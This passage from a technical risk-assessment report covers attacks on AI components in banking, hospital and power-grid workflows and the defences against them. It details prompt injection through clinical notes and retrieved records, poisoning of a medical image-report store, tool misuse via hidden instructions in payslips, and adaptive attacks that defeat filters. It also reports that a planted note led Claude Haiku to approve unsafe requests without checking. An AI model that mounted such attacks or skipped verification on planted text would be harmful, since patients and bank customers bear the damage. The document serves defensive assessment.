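For the other two routes, the attacker's goal mattered more than the overall rate suggests:

| Goal | Attacks on each version | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a clinical field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
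| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Use a tool without permission | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the COVID-19 result or its probability. The other three revealed technical details such as the system's instructions, and none revealed a patient's record.

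The redesign removed the access that an attacker needed to steal records or misuse a tool, but the agent still wrote diagnoses, which was all an attacker needed to change one. Two attacks written as doctors' notes told the agent what COVID-19 probability to report, and both worked against all five models in both versions. An altered report looks like any other, so a clinician has little reason to question it.

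GPT-5.4-mini, the only model in the study released in 2026, showed the same pattern. The success rate fell from 30% to 10% for attacks through retrieved records and from 35% to 20% for attacks through clinical fields, with 20 attacks in each case.

The study compares a complete redesign with an unusually weak original, so it can't show which change helped most. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked before. The filter accounts for at most six of these and the tool list for another six, and Kearns could not attribute the remaining 31. He also scored all the attacks himself, sorted them by goal after seeing the results, and did not test attackers who adapted to the new defences.

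Kearns suggests having the software copy the X-ray classifier's result into the report after the language model has finished, so that planted text cannot change the result. He has not tested this approach. It would protect the result from the language model, but not from an altered X-ray that fools the classifier.

### A poisoned store of images and reports

Some medical systems keep a retrieval store of images from past cases, each paired with a report. When a new X-ray arrives, the search software finds the most similar stored image and gives the paired report to the model as evidence.

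Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked both the image and the report in an entry. They altered images very slightly so that the search software would rate them as similar to images from many different patients. They then paired these images with false but plausible reports, which might understate how severe a disease was or name another disease that looks similar. Blatant errors would have worked less well, because models often have enough medical knowledge to reject them.

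Unlike many earlier attacks, this one did not require the attacker to know users' questions in advance. The attacker also did not need to know which entries the search had returned or the language model's parameters. The attack worked about as well when the researchers could only observe the search software's outputs as when they knew its parameters.

But the attacker had to add entries to the store and have a sample of images like those in it. Such a sample is easier to get for medical images, because one chest X-ray looks much like another. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker could collect one by querying the system. Getting false entries into the store may be harder, depending on whether it accepts cases from outside the hospital.

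The researchers added 40 false entries, less than 1% of the store. Averaged over all models and tasks, performance fell by 8.78%, but the effect varied so widely that an assessor can't use the average to predict the effect on a particular task. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5's score for classifying images of colorectal polyps fell from 69 to about 49. The score was 30 in cases where the search found a false entry. For yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 94 before the attack and at least 92 after it.

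Filters for unusual images, unusual text or reports that didn't match their images made little difference. In the main tests, the model was given only one retrieved entry. A system that retrieves several entries would be more likely to include a false one, but might also include genuine cases that contradict it.

### How tools raise the stakes

An instruction hidden in a payslip could make a bank's document agent enter a false income, but the applicant could get the same result by forging the income figure.

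Suppose the bank also lets the agent update account details, so that customers don't have to retype a new address. A hidden instruction could then make the agent change the phone number or payment details of a customer who has never applied for a loan, which a forged payslip could not do. The attacker doesn't need that customer's password, because the agent makes the change with its own access.

The person who uploads a document may not know that it contains hidden text, for example if a dishonest broker prepared an applicant's paperwork.

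Ma and colleagues describe two ways to misuse an agent's tools. An attacker can make the agent use a tool that nobody asked for, as in the example above, or use the right tool with the wrong values. The second can happen when an applicant asks the bank to pay a loan into the account shown on a bank statement, because the agent has to copy the account number from the statement. If someone has altered that number, the agent uses the right tool but sends the money to a thief.

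Small permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are routine tasks separately but together amount to a ransomware attack. At the bank, changing a phone number, requesting a new login code and changing payment details are all ordinary requests, but in that order they could give a criminal control of an account.

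Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to the document, as in "do whatever this letter asks." A bank can reduce its risk by giving the agent only requests that specify the action, such as "update the address from this letter."

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Kurakin and colleagues note that Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences in 2025 by adapting their attacks to each one. Attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

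Ma and colleagues gave their attacker less information. The attacker did not know which defence the agent used or what the user had asked for, and could see only whether each attempt worked. A language model used these results to rewrite the planted text. These conditions are realistic for someone who posts public reviews, or for an applicant who can submit many documents and see which accounts change. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback would do worse.

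**Input filtering** screens text for planted instructions before the model reads it. PIGuard, a filter built for this purpose, stopped every attack in a standard test with GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacker's attempts got through. Kearns's filter rejected only two of the 20 attacks in clinical fields, both of which used obvious phrases about ignoring or overriding instructions. Attacks written as clinical notes passed. A stricter filter would also block genuine notes, since doctors routinely write instructions to each other.

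A filter also has to check the same text that the model receives. Kearns's filter did not check retrieved records. Amanna and Shinde add that an attacker with access to the underlying computers could alter a prompt in memory after the filter had approved it. Filtering requires few resources and removes crude attacks, but a bank shouldn't give an agent more authority because its inputs are filtered.

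**Separation of privileges** denies the model that reads untrusted text access to sensitive data and tools. At a bank, one model could read a payslip and return only an income figure, which another program would check and store. The figure might be false, but a number can't contain an instruction to change an account. If the first model returned a written summary, the summary could carry hidden instructions to any model that read it.

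CaMeL, a design that Kearns describes, uses the user's request to fix the sequence of steps before the agent retrieves any data. It also tracks where each value came from and where it may go. CaMeL completed most tasks in a standard test with provable security, though fewer than an unprotected agent. The proof covers the agent's actions and does not establish that the documents it retrieves are accurate.

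**Source restrictions** limit who can add or change the material the model reads. They suit a retrieval store, because the utility can accept manuals only from named engineers and keep every earlier version. The attack by Yang and colleagues fails if the attacker can't add an entry, and their results suggest blocking false entries is easier than finding them later. But an attacker with an approved engineer's password could still add a false entry. Hospitals also have to accept letters from other hospitals, and banks have to accept payslips from applicants.

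**Fixed tool permissions** limit the damage after the other defences have failed. Let $q$ be the trusted request, $u$ the untrusted text and $P(q)$ the set of actions that the software allows for that request. If the software decides $P(q)$ before the agent reads $u$, and blocks every other action, then for any single action

$$\text{harm}(q, u) \le \max_{a \in P(q)} \text{harm}(a) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

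Whatever the attacker writes, no single action can be worse than the most harmful one on the list, so the bank needs a short list with narrow entries. For example, "pay into an account already verified in the customer's name" is much safer than "change payment details", which is dangerous. The assessor must also look for sequences of actions that are harmful in combination.

On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker of Ma and colleagues weakened four of five apparently strong defences, but not Progent, a tool-permission system. Progent's developers report that their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). If those rates held at the bank, 1,000 hostile documents would produce about 5 to 42 successful attacks.

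That evaluation identifies the language model that writes Progent's permissions as the system's weak point. If untrusted text can influence that model, the set $P$ depends on $u$ as well as $q$, and the limit no longer holds. For a narrow task such as reading payslips, the bank can avoid this by having a person write the permissions in advance. An assistant with open-ended duties is harder to restrict because nobody can list its legitimate actions beforehand.

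A tool list also depends on each tool doing what its name suggests. Kearns points out that his list would block a new tool from a compromised supplier but would not detect a change in how a permitted tool behaves.

An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that any of these defences work. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, reports an attempt to test the method with an adaptive attack. The attack never succeeded against most of the systems tested, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the search itself had failed. An assessor who receives a report of zero successful attacks should ask whether the same attacker ever broke an undefended version of the system.

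## Checks between a model's output and an action

A corrupted output leads to harm only if it gets past every later check. For example, a planted instruction might make a bank's document agent record a false income, but this does no harm if the loan officer notices the error or the lending software refuses the loan.

Let $A$ mean that the attack corrupts the output, $R$ that the reviewer misses the error and $L$ that an automatic limit fails to block the action. The chance of harm per attempt is

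$$P(\text{harm}) = P(A) \times P(R \mid A) \times P(L \mid A, R)$$

where $P(R \mid A)$ is the chance of $R$ given that $A$ has happened. Suppose the attack works half the time, the loan officer misses one false income in ten, and the lending software caps each loan at a multiple of income. If the cap uses a tax record and fails one time in ten, whatever the officer does, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the cap uses the income that the agent recorded, it will usually fail when the officer does. With a 90% failure rate in those cases, the chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. Over 200 attempts, the bank could expect one bad loan with the first design and nine with the second.

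Testing the cap with correct incomes would not reveal the difference. Measuring each check separately isn't enough either, because if two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The assessor has to send the same corrupted outputs through both checks and count how often both fail.

### Checks that share the same evidence

Adding more checkers does little good if they all rely on the same false data. If someone has altered a transformer's limit in the utility's manual, each additional language model that reads the manual will confirm the first model's advice.

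Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem in local electricity networks with many solar panels. Operators sometimes hold back solar output because it raises the voltage on nearby lines. In the study, an AI agent or other software requests the release of some of that output, and a safety gate approves or rejects the request. An ordinary gate predicts the new voltages with a computer model of the network and approves the request if none is more than 5% above the nominal level.

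The agent and the gate both rely on an estimate of the network's state, which depends partly on readings that solar units send through cloud services. An attacker who controls those readings can make voltages look lower than they are. The residual test, which looks for readings that don't fit together, rarely catches this because local networks have few other meters to check the solar readings against.

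Xia's gate approves a request only if the ordinary gate does and the request passes two further checks. For the first, the gate reads smart meters at the four points where it expects the voltage to rise most. It requires

$$y_j + \Delta \hat{v}_j \le V_{\max} \quad \text{at every meter } j$$

where $y_j$ is the meter's reading, $\Delta \hat{v}_j$ is the predicted rise and $V_{\max}$ is the voltage limit. Suppose the voltage at one point is 104.6% of nominal, the attacker makes it look like 104.0%, and the request would add 0.8 points. The ordinary gate predicts 104.8% and approves. The new gate predicts 105.4% and refuses.

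For the second check, the gate releases a quarter or half of the requested output and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. The comparison can expose errors in the network records.

Xia simulated a standard 123-bus network with 26 solar installations and tested 1,654 requests, all of which would bring the voltage close to the limit. The attacker controlled the solar readings but not the smart meters.

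| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the same solar units | 94% | 3% |
| Smart-meter readings plus predicted rise | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a partial release | 3.1% | 22% |

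Asking the solar units for a second reading barely helped, because the attacker falsified that too. The wider margins blocked more attacks but also blocked most safe requests, since every one in the test was within 1% of the limit. Because the test used only these borderline safe requests, the new gate would probably reject far fewer than 22% of safe requests in ordinary operation.

How a gate uses independent readings also affects how many unsafe requests it approves. Xia compared two gates set to reject similar shares of safe requests. One gate compared the four smart meters' readings directly with the voltage limit and approved 8% of unsafe requests. The other fed the same readings into the state estimate and approved 32%, because the false solar readings partly outweighed the meter readings.

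Xia then designed attacks against the new gate. One falsified how much power the solar units were already producing, so the network model predicted too small a rise and the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands, but targeted attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests approved. The meters can also share errors with the network model, because their phase labels came from the same records. When those records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the supply's three phases, the new gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate.

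In a further experiment, three Claude models made the requests and usually read the smart meters themselves. Without a gate, the false solar readings alone never led them to cause a violation. But after Xia planted a note saying that verification was unnecessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. When the new gate was available as an optional tool, Haiku called it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet 5.5 in 100%. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce their violations, because almost all the remaining ones had passed it. The compulsory gate did block all 72 violations by a simple script that never checked anything.

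The results come from one simulated network at single moments, and the attacker searched a limited set of attacks. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which would be too slow for some decisions.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Many organisations rely on a person as the independent check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

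The researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations that half the doctors received. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 84.9% and 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with correct advice, so the errors probably had a larger effect on the other three than the averages suggest.

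In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors on dermatology questions. The doctors chose an answer, saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

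This doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, since a doctor who finds an answer convincing may also judge its sources more generously. The result is still worrying when a retrieval store has been poisoned, because the cited document then does support the false answer.

Experienced reviewers catch more of a model's errors than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An attacker who corrupts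 only a few of a model's outputs benefits from the same trust, because the other outputs remain good.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, found that false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in reading X-rays, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students.

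These experiments did not involve real attackers or loan officers, but they suggest that a 10% miss rate may be too low. Chanda and colleagues' doctors gave up correct answers about 65% of the time when a source seemed to support the AI. If the loan officer missed false incomes at that rate, the chance of harm would be 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.0325, even with an independent cap.

### What a reviewer needs

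A reviewer needs enough time to find an error. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then again, at least four weeks later, with an AI-sorted worklist and partly completed reports. For X-rays the AI had labelled normal, the median reporting time fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of all cases but added one that the AI had missed in only 3.1%. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so the faster readings may have been just as good. But if an attacker hid a tumour from the classifier, the X-ray could be labelled normal and reviewed for only a few seconds.

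Attackers can also use up reviewers' time. Ten fraud analysts who each work eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them, or five minutes for each of 960 alerts. If an attacker triggers another 3,840 alerts, the analysts have only one minute for each alert.

The reviewer also needs information that the attacker has not corrupted. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, tested traffic-light colours on ChatGPT's recommendations, based on accuracy ratings by three other models. Half of the recommendations contained errors. Doctors who saw the colours and ChatGPT's general accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. Such ratings can help catch errors that only one model makes, but if an attacker had removed an allergy from the patient's record, all three models could rate a dangerous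 prescription as safe.

A reviewer needs the authority to reject the model's output and a practical alternative to it. A control-room operator who distrusts a plan for restoring power can't do much if the only other choice is to leave a district without electricity. An older plan, or a procedure for reconnecting one small area at a time, would make it realistic to reject the model's plan. Managers can also discourage rejection if they ask staff to justify every disagreement with the model but never an agreement.

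### Harm from the order of a worklist

A radiologist who reads every scan may still read the urgent one too late. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, which researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote, gives formulas for the delay. Suppose one radiologist takes an average time $S$ per scan, is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, and finishes the current scan before starting a flagged one. If the model flags a share $f$ of scans, and flagged and unflagged scans take equally long on average, the formulas in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* simplify to

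$$W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{1 - f\rho}, \qquad W_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{(1 - f\rho)(1 - \rho)}$$

If each reading takes 30 minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, patients wait an average of 120 minutes when nobody reorders the list. If the model flags 20% of scans to be read first, those patients wait an average of 29 minutes and the others 143. An attacker who suppresses one patient's flag therefore adds nearly two hours to that patient's expected wait.

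An attacker can also add false flags. If the model flags 60% of scans, flagged patients wait 46 minutes and the others wait 231. The average over all patients is still 120 minutes, so a hospital that monitors only the average would not notice either attack. The researchers have not validated their multi-device model against clinical data.

One remedy is a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moves to the front of the list, as *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes. This rule depends on arrival time rather than the classifier's output, so it still works when the flag is wrong. But in the example above, a 60-minute maximum would apply to so many unflagged scans that the list would largely return to order of arrival. The hospital would lose most of the benefit of triage, which can be large. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*,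 a 2026 review, cites evidence that reordering worklists cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for alerts that leave the order unchanged.

### Limits, delays and second approvals

Fixed limits can also restrict doses, payments and switching operations, provided that the attacker can't change the data the limits depend on. Suppose a drug has a maximum dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram. A 20-kilogram child can have 300 milligrams, but if a false record gives the weight as 60 kilograms, the prescribing software will allow 900. The software should use a recent measurement from the ward's scales. Even then, the limit would not stop a normal dose of a drug the child is allergic to.

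An attacker can get around a cap of $1,000 per payment by splitting a $20,000 theft into 20 payments. A daily cap of $2,000 per account limits the total loss to $2,000 times the number of accounts the attacker controls times the number of days before the bank notices.

On the power grid, protective relays measure the current themselves and disconnect an overloaded line. They can prevent damage even if the load forecast is wrong, but customers still lose power.

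Delays are useful only if someone can discover the error in the meantime. A bank could hold a first payment to a new recipient for a day and alert the customer at a phone number that nobody has changed recently. The same delay could harm someone whose wages or rent depend on the payment, and a delay of a few hours could kill a patient with a blood clot.

Two-person approval adds little if the second person reads the same summary and can see that a colleague has approved it. The second person should work from the original documents and record a decision before seeing the first person's. If the two disagree, they should go back to the evidence. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they could then change it, and many gave up a correct answer.

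A reversible action gives staff time to correct a mistake, but only if they notice it. If they can't reverse the whole action, they can sometimes begin with a small part, as Xia's gate does. A utility could reconnect one street, measure its load, and compare the result with the forecast before reconnecting the district. The first step must also be safe, since even a partial release of solar power can push the voltage over the limit.

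### Working without the component

An organisation may have to switch off a component because of an attack, or lose it when a supplier's service fails. Switching it off can cause harm. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* warns that abruptly isolating a compromised system could interrupt monitoring or treatment during a procedure. Hospitals therefore need to decide in advance who can disconnect each component and how staff will continue without it.

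A written manual procedure works only if there are enough people to carry it out. The hospital where Sridharan and colleagues ran their study reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year, or about 397 a day. If the median times in the study were averages, reporting them would take about 13 hours a day without AI and 3.5 hours with it. A hospital that reduced its staffing to 3.5 hours a day could report only about 105 X-rays a day during an AI outage, and the backlog would grow by 292 a day.

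Staff may also have lost practice, or never had it. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments found that inexperienced readers were more easily misled, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a 2025 study, identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable to over-reliance. These studies compared people with different amounts of experience and did not track anyone's skills over time, so they do not show how quickly skills fade. A hospital could measure this by having staff work without the component on scheduled days and recording their speed and accuracy. Working without it would also help them keep their skills.

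The fallback must not depend on what has failed. A backup model from the same supplier may stop at the same time, and staff may be unable to open a manual procedure stored on the affected network. Staff who work by hand from a corrupted patient record can make the same mistake as the model.

An attacker may force the fallback to disrupt the service or because the manual process is easier to deceive. Suppose an attack has a 0.5% chance of causing harm in normal operation and a 10% chance when staff work by hand. If the attacker can force the fallback in one attempt out of five, the overall chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.024, or 2.4%, almost five times the chance in normal operation.

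Security checks can make it easier for an attacker to block safe requests. When the records in Xia's simulation showed a switch in the wrong position, the ordinary gate's tests for bad data led it to reject every safe request. An attacker could stop the gate from approving anything by planting an inconsistency like this, and would not need to hide it.

The bank has a similar problem if someone overloads its fraud model with requests. A payment system that releases payments without a score lets fraud through, while one that holds them all stops customers from paying anyone. The bank could release small payments to recipients the customer has paid before and hold the rest. It would still need a daily cap, because a criminal who knows the rule could make a small payment to their own account first and then cause the overload.

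## Ranking components by workflow risk

An organisation with dozens of models can't examine them all equally closely, so it has to decide where to start. Sophistication is a poor guide to harm, though the most sophisticated model tends to attract attention first. A bank might use a large language model to draft internal memos and a short script to release payments. An attacker can steal money by controlling the script, but corrupting the memos wastes staff time.

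The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

A component's sophistication affects how likely it is to fail. It still matters when the assessor plans the tests, because a complex model can fail in more ways and is harder to check. The damage a failure does depends on the component's place in the workflow and on whether it advises, recommends or acts.

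### Materiality in SR 26-2

In April 2026, the three main US bank regulators revised their joint guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The guidance bases a model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank, on exposure and purpose. Exposure is the significance of the model's output to business decisions. A bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, for example. Purpose is the nature and importance of the model's use. A model that helps the bank manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.

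A model's overall risk depends on its materiality and, separately, on its inherent risk, which includes its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

The guidance also recommends assessing the aggregate risk from models, because they can depend on each other or share data, assumptions and methods. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

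The guidance has three limits for a security assessor. It defines model risk by financial consequences, so a hospital can't adopt the definition unchanged. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which could leave out the OCC's rules-based payment agent. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and evolving rapidly, although it still expects banks to choose suitable controls for them.

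In the bank's lending workflow, SR 26-2 covers the credit model, but the last exclusion leaves out the document agent that supplies the applicant's income. If separate teams assess the two, each may assume that the other has checked the income field. The credit model's validators have grounds to check it, since the guidance includes input quality in inherent risk.

### The OCC's tiers

The OCC issued its own framework on 4 November 2026, mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The bulletin that announced it, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the framework as support for examiners. The bulletin's title is the term that US federal agencies now use for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The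 OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

The framework includes four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces. The table below condenses them.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
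| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, code assistance that changes internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, assisted research |
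| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no exposure to customer or financial data; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general code assistance |

Code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4. The same coding model could belong in either, depending on whether it suggests code to a programmer or changes who can read customer records.

Seven factors determine the tier: decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes explainability as whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough to meet legal duties, such as telling applicants why they were rejected. Provenance includes whether the bank built the system or relies on another company's model, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory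 Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The same article notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier.

A tier indicates how much is at stake. The assessor still needs the threat model to estimate how likely an attack is, because none of the seven factors directly measures how easily an attacker could corrupt the component.

### Applying the factors to the bank

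An assessor can borrow the factors for all three bank components, including the two that SR 26-2 already covers. The entries below are illustrative.

| Factor | Fraud model | Credit model | Document agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision consequences | Releases or holds a payment | Influences whether an applicant gets a loan | Supplies the income that the credit model uses |
| Reversibility | Low: released money may be gone | High until the bank pays out the loan | High if someone compares the field with another source |
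| Customer or financial impact | High: affects every payment | High: affects every applicant | As high as the credit model's when income decides the case |
| Autonomy | Acts without approval | A loan officer approves | Fills in fields without approval |
| Data sensitivity | High: account history | High: credit files | High: payslips and bank statements |
| Explainability | Staff may struggle to explain a score | The bank must be able to give reasons for a refusal | Staff can compare each field with the document |
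| Provenance | Built by the bank, with outside data | Built by the bank, with credit-bureau data | Adapted from another company's base model |
| Resulting tier | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The document agent is the easiest component to underrate because it never decides on a loan and resembles the OCC's Tier 3 example of summarising documents for credit memos. But it handles sensitive payslips, and nobody approves each field before the credit model reads it. If the bank also lets it change customers' payment details, the agent belongs in Tier 1. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

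The credit model is in Tier 2 only because a loan officer reviews its recommendations. If the bank started approving small loans automatically at night, the same model would be making real-time credit decisions, a Tier 1 use.

The human review also has to be genuine. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone acts on it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Crowell & Moring advise banks not to let human review become "a nominal click", and suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether it works. An assessor could check how often loan officers reject the model's recommendations and how long they spend on each one. If officers approve every loan in ten seconds, the assessor should rank the credit model as if it had no human review.

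### Physical harm and time to act

Hospitals and utilities need two changes to the OCC's factors. Physical harm should take the place of customer or financial impact as the main measure of severity. The assessor should also add the time available to act. In practice, an action is reversible only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{correct}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time staff take to notice the error, $t_{\text{correct}}$ the further time they need to correct it, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ the time from the action to the harm. Suppose a nurse gives a drug 40 minutes after a doctor prescribes it, and a pharmacist reviews the prescription after two hours. Staff could have cancelled the prescription at any time before the dose, but the review comes 80 minutes too late. The assessor should rate this prescription as irreversible unless an earlier check exists.

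*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of authority for clinical AI. At A0, the lowest, a system provides information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action that a person must authorise for that particular patient. At A3 it carries out limited actions without authorisation for each patient, and at A4 it manages care adaptively. Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action, so a single component can have more than one level. The hospital's X-ray classifier would plausibly be at A1 when it advises a radiologist about an abnormality, but at A3 when it reorders the worklist without anyone's approval.

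These levels describe authority and don't measure severity. The record summariser might be only at A0 or A1, yet if it omitted an allergy, a patient could die. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether different people would assign the same levels and whether the scheme improves care.

The next table adapts the OCC's tiers to the other two workflows. The last two columns show how an independent check could change the result. All entries are illustrative.

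| Component | Serious outcome | Time before harm | Independent check | Tier with check | Tier without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier in an emergency department | A collapsed lung goes unread | Minutes to hours | Maximum wait for every scan | 2 | 1 |
| Record summariser | A patient receives a drug they are allergic to | Minutes to hours | Prescribing software reads the original allergy list | 2 | 1 |
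| Load forecaster | Restoration fails and customers stay without power | Minutes | Planner tests higher and lower loads | 2 | 1 |
| Restoration planner | Switching causes a second outage | Seconds after the command | Protective relays disconnect overloaded lines | 1 | 1 |
| Control-room assistant | An operator closes the wrong switch | Minutes | Operator reads the original procedure | 3 | 2 |

The planner stays in Tier 1 because the relays would not prevent an outage. The classifier's tier depends on where the hospital uses it. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster reading did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. A suppressed flag would therefore probably do less harm in that setting than in an emergency department, and Tier 3 might be enough.

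The assessor should record the component's tier both with and without the check. The tier without the check indicates how much evidence the organisation needs that the check works. If a hospital recorded only that its summariser was in Tier 2, someone might later remove the allergy check to speed up prescribing, without realising that the rating depended on it.

### What a numerical score can hide

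Tiers group components but leave those within a tier unordered. Many organisations try to solve this with a score. STRIDE-AI, whose threat categories an earlier section applied to the summariser, includes one:

$$R = L \times I$$

The risk score is $L \times I$, where $L$ is the likelihood of an attack and $I$ is its impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call scores of 20 or more critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium and 5 or less low. An attack has a likelihood of 1 if it needs significant resources and no public tools exist for it, such as tampering with a model's weights. It has a likelihood of 5 if automated tools let almost anyone carry it out. An impact of 5 means a catastrophic outcome. A catastrophic attack with a likelihood of 1 therefore scores 5, which counts as low.

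The trouble comes from multiplying ordinal ratings, which put things in order but don't measure the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nothing in the scale makes it twice as bad. Suppose likelihood ratings of 1 to 5 stand for yearly chances of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and impact ratings stand for losses of $10,000, $100,000, $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. Four risks at the bank might then compare like this:

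| Illustrative risk | L | I | Score | Band | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get fraudulent payments past the fraud model | 4 | 3 | 12 | High | $200,000 |
| Applicants inflate their incomes on small loans | 5 | 2 | 10 | Medium | $60,000 |
| An insider resets the fraud threshold so that every payment passes | 2 | 5 | 10 | Medium | $1,000,000 |
| A supplier's tampered update releases large payments | 1 | 5 | 5 | Low | $100,000 |

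The insider has the largest expected loss but scores lower than the customers and the same as the inflated incomes. The tampered update ranks last, although its expected loss is greater than that of the inflated incomes. Choosing different numbers for the same ratings can also change the order. If the bank labelled the highest impact 10 instead of 5, the insider's score would rise to 20 and the insider would rank first.

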